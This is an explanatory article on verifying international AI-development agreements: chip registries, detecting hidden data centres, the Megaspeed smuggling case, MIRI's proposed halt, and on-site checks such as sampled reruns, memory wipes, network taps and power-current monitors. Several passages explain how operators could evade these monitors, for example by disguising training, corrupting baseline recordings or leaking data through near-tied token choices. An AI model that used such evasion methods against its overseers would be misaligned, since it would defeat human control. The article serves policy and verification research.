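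A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. In theory this removes the trade-off, but both states would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the rival's intelligence service had not recruited any of them. Governments have a reason to doubt this, because the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government in the 1990s.

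A state can let inspectors in more safely if it has the right to withdraw when the agreement starts to harm its interests. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state can always end monitoring before it arms. Doing so immediately warns the other state, so the monitored state loses the advantage of surprise, but the other state can no longer exploit what inspectors would have seen next. The other state can accept a right to withdraw as long as it has time to respond.

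How easily a state can leave also depends on who controls the hardware. Harack and colleagues discuss licensing systems, under which chips work only with a regularly renewed digital permit. A state that issues its own permits, with the other side watching, could leave the agreement and keep using all its chips. If the other side issued them, a state that left could lose the use of its chips, but each government would have given its rival the power to turn off part of its economy. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept that at the start. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could instead move some of their computing power to neutral countries, gradually and at the same pace. A state that withdrew would lose the chips it had placed there. If those chips were a small share of its total, the arrangement would leave its core interests largely untouched, but it would also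 do little to stop a government that had decided to race.

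## Finding and counting the chips

A state can open its data centres to inspectors, or move some of its chips to a neutral country, and still alarm a rival that suspects it of hiding other chips elsewhere. The two sides therefore need a count that includes any chips that either has not declared.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because nearly all the chips come from a handful of factories, while a data centre could be almost anywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates tracking new chips from searching for those that already exist when an agreement begins. If the tracking works, the search has to succeed only once, because no new chips can be added to the hidden ones.

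### From the factory to the registry

Several steps in the supply chain depend on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC is the main maker of advanced chips and also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that fast, stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory.

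Inspectors could use these points to check one count against another. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory. If the three makers deliver 6.6 million stacks in a year and TSMC reports packaging a million chips, the surplus would be enough for another 100,000 chips. Somebody would have to explain the surplus, though the cause may be innocent, such as breakage or unsold stock.

Each finished chip would then enter a registry with its serial number, owner and location. For any one country, the number of chips missing from the registry is

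hidden = made + imported − exported − scrapped − registered

Every term on the right will contain some error.

A registry also goes out of date as soon as chips move. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Future chips might report their position by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location, which should suit a government that worries about missile strikes. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the answers from somewhere else. The method therefore probably can't be used until chips resist tampering better.

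Sales records and company documents show who owns many of the chips already in use. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing power, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular data centres, although it looked only for large ones and relied on public sources.

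### Looking for data centres from outside

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Researchers usually measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, and 10,000 of these draw about 10 megawatts. Almost all of that power becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it looks out of place on a fairly small building. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres identified every one in his sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

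Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection from outside works fairly well down to about 10,000 chips and gets much worse below that. They acknowledge that this figure is based only on Clymer's analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they think outsiders cannot rule out a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be hard to hide.

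Electricity records can shorten the list of places to inspect, but they can't show which of them do AI work. Data centres, like smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, draw a steady load day and night, while most shops and offices don't. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could probably visit all of those above 10 megawatts, but not all of those above 0.1. A foreign government also needs the local utility's help to see the records, while it can use satellites without asking anyone.

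Customs records can show when a shipment of servers crossed a border and who was supposed to receive it. But they depend on honest declarations, and they do not show where the servers went afterwards or who is using them.

A site visit gives the best evidence about one building on one day. Inspectors can count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. But they have to know or suspect that the site exists, and if they find an empty room, they still have to work out where its contents went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, which include intelligence work and whistleblower reports.

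### What 10,000 missed chips could do

Suppose all of these methods together miss 10,000 H100-class chips. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its rated speed, and the owner runs them for 90 days:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025. The hidden chips could perform six to eight times as many operations.

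There are few reliable figures for how much computation the very largest models take to train, but the hidden cluster would supply much less. Running 100,000 H100-class chips at the same speed for the same 90 days would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, ten times the hidden cluster's total. If a frontier run takes 10^27 operations, the hidden cluster would need almost eight years to complete one.

A state with 10,000 secret chips therefore could not overtake a rival that was training at full scale, but it could pull far ahead of a rival that kept its training under a low limit set by an agreement.

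Better algorithms make a hidden stock more valuable over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, the figures change quickly:

| Years from now | What 10,000 hidden chips can do in 90 days, in today's operations | Chips needed for a run that takes 100,000 today |
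|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 8.4 × 10^26 | 3,700 |

A project that satellites would very likely notice today would fall below the 10,000-chip line in a little over two years. The trend is an average, and single inventions have brought much larger jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. But a secret team might fall behind the trend if it could not exchange ideas with researchers elsewhere, or if the agreement also slowed public research.

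Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. If spreading the work wasted a fifth of the computing power, the 10,000 chips would still perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Searching for large buildings would then work much less well, but counting chips would still work, because the gap in the registry would be 10,000 chips wherever they were.

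Growing Chinese production would make the count less reliable. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could report what they sell, but a chip that Chinese firms make and package entirely at home might involve none of them. Inspectors would have to watch the Chinese factories. They could probably find them, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret in the next few years. Counting every chip the factories make would be harder. If China made 500,000 chips a year and inspectors counted 98 percent of them, they would miss 10,000 a year. Slower chips would do less damage, since it would take 20,000 chips at half the H100's speed to do the work in the example. Still, 10,000 is less than 1 percent of the chips that Epoch already attributes to China.

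### The Megaspeed investigation

The United States has spent about two years investigating what happened to a large number of Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. American rules bar the sale of these kinds of chips to Chinese buyers. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a New York Times investigation alleged that Megaspeed had either sent chips on to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

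The American authorities have confirmed much less than this. In mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed that the investigation had begun in 2024, after Commerce noticed suspicious activity (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American officials inspected the company with help from the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges.

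On 23 November, Commerce filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips.

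Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in agreements, some overlapping, from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest orders for H100 and H200 servers, which total about 6,500 machines. At eight chips a server, a common design, that would be about 52,000 chips, or five times the hidden stock in the example above. Reuters could not establish which orders went through, who ended up using all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the necessary export licences.

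Local investigations have not settled the matter either. At the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks but no AI chips, according to an unnamed official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The official also alleged that investigators believe much of the company's hardware passed through Indonesia to China, but the police did not confirm this. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had spent months trying to find out whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary had re-exported any chips, and still did not know. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Megaspeed says it takes the export rules seriously, and it has hired an American law firm to lead what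 CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) describes as a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

The American investigators had the manufacturer's records, a cooperative host government and a visit to the company, yet more than a year later the public still does not know where all the chips are. The investigators may know more than they have published. They also had to reconstruct the chips' movements after the sale, which is much harder than following each chip from the factory. A registry and location checks would have given them serial numbers to look for.

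Sales records alone can sometimes support a prosecution. In a separate case, prosecutors in Singapore have charged two other firms and identified 41 transactions in which the firms allegedly bought 917 servers containing restricted Nvidia hardware. No court has tested the evidence yet.

The allegations against Megaspeed also show why counting chips is not enough. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border, so a registry would have to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes a new US licence requirement for high-end chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries. The requirement creates a record when a chip is exported but does not by itself track the chip afterwards. Equipment may also have to be moved after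 investigators have found it. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data-centre company DayOne decided in early December to end its dealings with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

### MIRI's proposal to gather the chips

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a much more demanding system. They consider a halt in development the only acceptable way to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

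The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would have been illegal under these rules, but people could keep using models that already exist.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small, unmonitored group of chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

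A larger hidden group of chips would not have this difficulty. The 10,000 missed chips would pass 10^24 operations, and so break the ban, in under three days. A cluster of 1,000 chips, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, would do it in about a month.

Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find existing chips using satellites, supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power data, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

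Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth finding even though new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at the monitored sites. Devices built into the chips might later reduce the need for visits. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling on training ineffective. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and intelligence work.

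The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Export controls would keep chips and chip-making equipment from countries that did not join. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means. These measures would be much easier to use against a small country than against the United States or China.

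### Objections to its feasibility and cost

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of MIRI's system to fail. They are more confident about monitored sites, where inspectors could cut the power as a last resort, and about new chips, because governments could halt production at the few factories that make them. But they assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, where mistrust would do the most damage.

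A higher limit would be easier to verify. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The 10,000 hidden chips would need years to reach that total, so the search could miss them without much immediate harm. But a higher limit would also allow far more capable models. MIRI's researchers prefer the low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

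They acknowledge that the plan would mean giving up useful capabilities, hurting industry and financial markets, ending the American lead and risking leaks of secrets during inspections. They think avoiding even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies all this, though a government that considers the risk tiny would disagree.

Another objection is that a system that concentrates chips, supervises training and tracks researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but expect worse without an agreement, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards, such as requiring several countries to share control. The ban on research may be harder to defend, because it would have to restrict general AI work while sparing useful applications such as self-driving cars, and the boundary between them would probably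 keep moving.

Gathering the chips also leaves them in working order. A country that quit the agreement could seize those on its own territory and start training almost at once. Dismantling the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would end most permitted uses of AI. MIRI's researchers chose to keep the chips and rely on good verification and a firm response.

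They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a halt, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A chip registry would be a good early step because it would be useful under almost any later limit, and the longer states wait to start one, the more chips somebody would eventually have to find.

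## Checking what declared data centres are computing

A registry can show that a data centre holds 100,000 advanced chips, but not what the chips are doing. If an American company runs such a centre and an agreement lets China check it, the United States is the Prover and China is the Verifier. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, gives examples of what a Prover might claim. One is that the chips serve users and train nothing. Another is that they are running the model that passed the agreed tests.

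*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and others, divides the Verifier's job at a declared site into three parts. The Verifier must check that the chips did the work the Prover declared, that this work complies with the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. A cheat will target whichever part is easiest to get around. If the Verifier would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of undeclared work, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 40 percent.

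### One claim, step by step

Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a check that could test the claim that a declared data centre's chips are not being used to train AI.

The company first declares its work. For each job, it keeps a record of the model, the input, the output, the chips and the time. Monitoring devices then compute a hash of each record, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the record. China receives only the hashes. It cannot work back from a hash to the record, so it learns nothing about the company's customers, but the company can no longer change a record undetected. Computer scientists call this a commitment.

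A commitment stops the company from changing a record later, but the record may have been false from the start. To check, China picks some of the hashes at random after the company has committed to them, and asks for the full records. The company loads these into a sealed group of computers that both sides have reason to trust. The computers run the approved model again on the recorded inputs and compare the new outputs with the recorded ones. If the company was secretly training a model, the approved model could not reproduce the traffic from that training. Only a verdict leaves the sealed computers, in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

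Finally, the two sides add up the chip time that the declared jobs needed and compare it with the time available. Without this step, the company could keep honest records of its public service while leaving its secret work unrecorded.

Cankaya wants evidence about every run of a model, because he thinks that totals, such as the share of chip time spent on training, show too little. He considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, the hardest violation to catch, because it involves no training and the model itself is approved. Finding it would require testing what users asked for and what they received, so the sealed computers would have to handle far more sensitive material than they would to check a simple ban on training.

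### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false, and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random. The probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a trillion records as for a million. The share of false records matters a great deal:

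| Share of records that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance | Equivalent in a centre with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,000 chips |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 100 chips |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10 chips |

The last column assumes that every record covers the same amount of chip time. As the previous section showed, 1,000 chips could break the limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about a month. To enforce a limit that low, the Verifier would need thousands of checks per period instead of hundreds. Computers could do this without much trouble. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 checks as its example.

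The calculation holds only if every record is available for sampling. Checking records will not reveal a job that the company never recorded. A missing record has to count as a failed check, or the company could claim to have lost the false ones. The Verifier should also pick long jobs more often than short ones, because the company could otherwise hide a month of secret work in one record among millions.

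The rerun may also miss a false record. If it catches only half of them, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding a 1 percent violation, instead of 95 percent. Even this may be enough to deter a state that wants to stay hidden. Cankaya points out that such a state should hold back when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds its expected gain. If it expects to gain 10 by cheating and would lose 40 if exposed, any chance of detection above 25 percent is enough. Like reciprocity, this deterrence fails if secret work might bring a decisive lead.

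### Why an honest rerun may not match

A model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed it. *LLM-42* (2026) traces these differences to the way computers round numbers. If a chip kept only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 would give 1,000 after rounding, and so would adding another 0.4. But if the chip added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of sums for each answer, and the order can change with the number of users they are serving.

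Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rounding difference rarely changes which token the model picks, but it can when two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Inspectors who simply compared whole answers would therefore accuse honest operators.

One solution is to make the runs repeatable. LLM-42 generates text quickly, then recomputes it in a fixed order and shows the user only the tokens that match. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. This requires some extra computation.

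The other solution is to tolerate small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), a trusted computer uses the operator's random seed, which is the starting point for the model's random choices. With the same seed, an honest run could produce few different tokens at each step, so the trusted computer can check the operator's tokens against its own predictions. The method almost perfectly distinguished a correct model from a copy with weights coarsely rounded to save computing power, within 300 tokens of output. A variant that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. These results are impressive against an operator who cuts corners, but a government that designed its cheating around the test would be harder to catch.

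To set the tolerance, the two sides could run honest work on many chips under many conditions, measure how much the results differ when the work is rerun, and allow slightly more than that difference. A tolerance that is too tight causes many false alarms. If the check wrongly flags one honest record in 1,000, an audit of 300 records has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and an audit of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. The Verifier therefore has to check whether there are more failures than the known error rate would explain, and examine the flagged records again.

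If the tolerance is too loose, an operator can smuggle out information in the choice between nearly tied tokens. If this choice comes up once in 100 tokens and carries one bit each time, a centre that produces a million tokens a second could leak 10,000 bits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take 25 years to send out, so the tolerance may be strict enough to stop a model from being leaked. But a page of text describing a new training method would take only a few seconds.

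### Accounting for the remaining chip time

In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips can run for a total of 72 million hours. Suppose reruns show that the declared jobs needed 68 million of those hours, and power meters show that the chips were idle for another 2.5 million. The remaining 1.5 million hours are equivalent to about 2,080 chips working all month on something unknown.

This check depends on accurate measurements. If the estimate of total chip time may be off by 10 percent, secret work equivalent to 10,000 chips could go unnoticed, as many as the search for hidden data centres might miss. The errors partly cancel out if they vary randomly from chip to chip, but not if every meter reads low. An operator could also claim that declared jobs took longer than they did and use the spare time for secret work. The RAND working paper therefore lists as an open problem how to estimate the fastest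 a given cluster could have done a given job.

Regularly erasing the chips' memory is a check on secret training that does not depend on meters. Training builds up a new model over weeks, while a chip that serves users can restart at any time from the approved weights. If the Verifier can ensure that only those weights survive each erasure, a secret training run would keep losing its progress unless its results could be stored elsewhere.

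Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with one way of proving that a computer's memory has been erased. The Prover fills its memory with numbers computed from a key that the Verifier supplies. The Verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time for the Prover to recompute them. The Prover can answer only if it stored the numbers, which leaves no room for other data. The engineers first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and then measured its speed on an H200 server. For a unit of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, they estimate that a wipe would take 43 minutes without the disks but might take more than 24 hours with them, because disks are slow to write.

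A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take 3 percent of the chips' time, which an operator might accept. A weekly 24-hour wipe would take 14 percent. Keeping the disks outside the monitored units would probably be better, although the Verifier would then have to watch the link between them. The engineers published a correction because their first results had left out part of the security requirement and so gave the wrong wipe times.

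### Three places to watch from

The Verifier can gather evidence inside the chips, on the cables or from outside. The RAND working paper treats these as separate layers, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance.

| | Security features in the chips | Taps on the network | Outside sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | The model, data and code on the chip | The data that chips exchange with each other or with the outside world | Power draw or other physical signals |
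| **What comes out** | A signed statement of what ran | Hashes, and later a verdict on sampled records | An estimate of the kind or amount of work |
| **What stays secret** | Everything else, if the chip resists attack | The content of the traffic, if the sealed computers do not leak | Nearly everything, because the signals are coarse |
| **What the two sides must trust** | The chip's designer, its factory and whoever holds its keys | The installation, the guards and the sealed computers | The sensors and the recordings used for comparison |
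| **What is unsolved** | Physical attacks, compromised suppliers, very large models | Fast links inside the data centre, exact reruns | Disguised work, false recordings, false alarms at scale |

If each of the three layers missed a violation 20 percent of the time and the failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But the failures may not be independent. Taps and sensors can both rely on the same sealed computers for the final comparison, so a flaw in those computers could defeat both. Of the eight published proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would use on-site inspectors, but only four include checks inside the chips or in devices attached to them.

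### Security features inside the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. If that software logs the chip's work and signs the log with a secret key stored in the chip, the log can serve as evidence of what the chip did. Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, protects data while a chip is working on it. Gu (2026) describes how parties that distrust each other can use it to run an AI job together without exposing their private data. To test a model, the developer would supply the encrypted weights and the Verifier would supply encrypted questions. Only a program that both parties had read in advance could unlock them, and the chip would sign the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used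 it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI developer, and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology.

This layer could give the most exact evidence of the three, but rivals have the least reason to trust it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers in May, notes that Confidential Computing requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and in how they manage its keys. It adds that current versions offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access and usually don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The research for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) produced security findings that were reported to Nvidia.

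A company that rents cloud computers can tolerate these weaknesses, because the cloud provider has little reason to attack its own machines. Under an agreement between states, the Prover owns the chips, can open them in private, and may have a national laboratory to help. The Verifier could ask for better chips, but designing and producing them would take years, and the Prover might have to replace its existing ones.

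### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world, a version of what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter. The taps hash everything that enters or leaves, and the Verifier can later ask to see some of the original data in a sealed facility.

The tap must not become a spying device, and the Prover must not be able to hide messages in the traffic. To prevent spying, a simple optical part splits the light in a fibre, giving the Prover an exact copy of everything the tap sends to the Verifier. The Prover can then confirm that only the correct hashes go out. To prevent hidden messages, the device rewrites the parts of each data packet that carry no content and evens out the timing. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers this requires,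 so neither can choose them.

The cost seems manageable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the edge of a data centre would be less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the centre. The operator would also have to store the data behind the hashes. At a million tokens a second and 200 bytes per token, a centre's outgoing data would fill about 6 petabytes a year, which is not much for a company that can afford 100,000 chips.

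Taps at the edge make it hard to get the results of secret work out, but they don't prevent the work. They also rely on guards and cameras to stop anyone from carrying out a disk. A state could still use a secret model inside the same building without sending it anywhere. Taps between the chips could catch this, but those links carry far more data, and Cankaya expects that taps on them would have to be installed in phases.

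A cheaper option is to limit the speed of connections between chips, which Scher and colleagues mention as a way to permit serving users while blocking training. A full training update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Sending text to users needs much less capacity. But video needs more than text, and the newer training methods mentioned earlier exchange less data, so a limit that works today may not work for long.

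### Sensors outside the chips

Power meters are attractive mainly because they expose the least about a company's secrets, but they also give inspectors the least information about what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

More detailed measurements make training easier to recognise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which software learned from labelled examples to recognise training and was right 97 or 98 percent of the time. But when operators disguised the training in ways the software had not seen, detection fell as low as 43 percent in one study and 48 percent in the other.

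Kimpson reverses the approach of learning what training looks like. His software learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training hidden in five ways. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, which alternated training with ordinary service, it caught all 188 episodes of training, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

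That would still be too many false alarms for a large site. If 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the estimate is based on a single alarm, and a Verifier could reduce the number by waiting until several chips behave oddly together before raising an alarm. The model in the experiment also had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapts to it.

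The more serious weakness is the recording of honest work to which the software compares everything else. If the recording leaves out something the operator does legitimately, the monitor often raises constant alarms. But some gaps can stop it from raising any. With one incomplete set of recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm. An operator can cause the same failure by training in secret while the Verifier is making the recording. The Verifier can guard against this by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test does not expose every corrupted recording.

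To obtain a recording it can trust, the Verifier therefore needs another way to know what the chips are doing while the recording is made. It could rerun the work during a short, closely supervised period and then rely on the sensors. The company would have to go through this again whenever it changed its software or models, which AI companies do often.

### Who makes the computers that do the checking

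Most of these methods ultimately need a place where secret records can be tested independently. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral, jointly verified data centre for this purpose. The Prover's secrets and the Verifier's tests would go in, and only the agreed results would come out. The RAND working paper describes a similar idea using small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure.

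Limiting the information that checks release protects secrets well. If each check returns only "pass" or "fail" and there are 3,000 checks a month, they release at most 36,000 bits a year, while a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter contains 8 trillion bits. But a single bit can still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a company uses a particular training method. Both sides therefore have to approve the questions as well as the format of the answers.

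They also have to agree on whose chips to use. China would suspect that an American chip was built to report "pass" regardless of the truth, and the United States would suspect that a Chinese chip was built to store or transmit the data it processed. Inspection would not resolve these suspicions, because an advanced chip has billions of parts and a saboteur could change it during design, manufacture or packaging. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking chips good enough against a highly capable opponent. Cankaya goes further and assumes that a state should never trust a processor it did not make itself, even after inspecting it.

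His solution does not need a chip that both sides trust. The Verifier relies on its own machines to get the right answer, while the Prover uses its own equipment to control what leaves the room. Several machines from different makers repeat the calculation, so a false result from one of them would stand out. Simple parts that people can examine, such as optical splitters, connect the machines. Confidential records stay inside the Prover's facility, and guards and sensors watch for anything that might carry data out by radio or sound.

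This seems more realistic than asking two rivals to build a trustworthy chip together, but it relies more on physical security. The Prover has to give a foreign machine access to its secrets and then make sure the machine never leaves with them. Reruns would also get harder because Chinese and American chips may round numbers differently, so the two sides would probably need a wider tolerance.

Cryptography could eventually remove much of the problem. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover can show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data that went into it, and the Verifier can check the proof on any computer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, though researchers have been closing the gap. Sampling helps because the Prover has to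 prove only the records that the Verifier picks. If a proof took a million times as much computation as the original job, 300 proofs a month would add 1 percent to the work of a data centre that handles a billion jobs a day. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback until they mature.

### Which model passed, and what the test is worth

Checking that a data centre runs the model that passed the agreed tests requires a slightly different method. The developer commits to a hash of the weights, the testers examine that exact model in a sealed environment, and later reruns confirm that users are getting answers from the same weights. Even slight retraining changes the hash. The commitment should also cover the software around the model, because a model may be capable of much more when it can search the web and run programs.

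*AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running is practical with current methods and commercially useful. Companies have reason to want such proof because it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype. Rival governments may therefore be able to use tools that companies have already paid for and tested on ordinary customers.

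Proving which model was tested does not prove that the test measures danger. The RAND working paper treats these as separate problems and acknowledges that existing tests of both risks and safeguards are limited. Suppose the two sides can confirm a model's identity with 99 percent reliability, and their test detects 70 percent of dangerous models. Together, the two steps would catch about 69 percent of dangerous models. Making the identity check 99.9 percent reliable would add less than one percentage point, while a test that detected 90 percent of dangerous models would add almost 20.

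Developers who know the test questions can prepare a model to pass. But if only the testing agency may see the questions, the other side cannot judge whether they are any good, which makes the test harder to improve. Two rivals could each contribute secret questions and accept a model only if it passes both sets. This would protect each side from a test that the other had made too easy, but not from one that was needlessly strict.

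A limit on training compute avoids the argument about tests, because computing operations are easier to define than danger. But compute is a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained on weapons data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

### The pilots of 2026

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm has described the system only in outline, without figures for how often the system detects a false record or wrongly flags an honest operator. The closest things to published results so far are the memory wipes and Kimpson's experiment, which used a chip that Amodo hosted, but these test only separate parts of the system.

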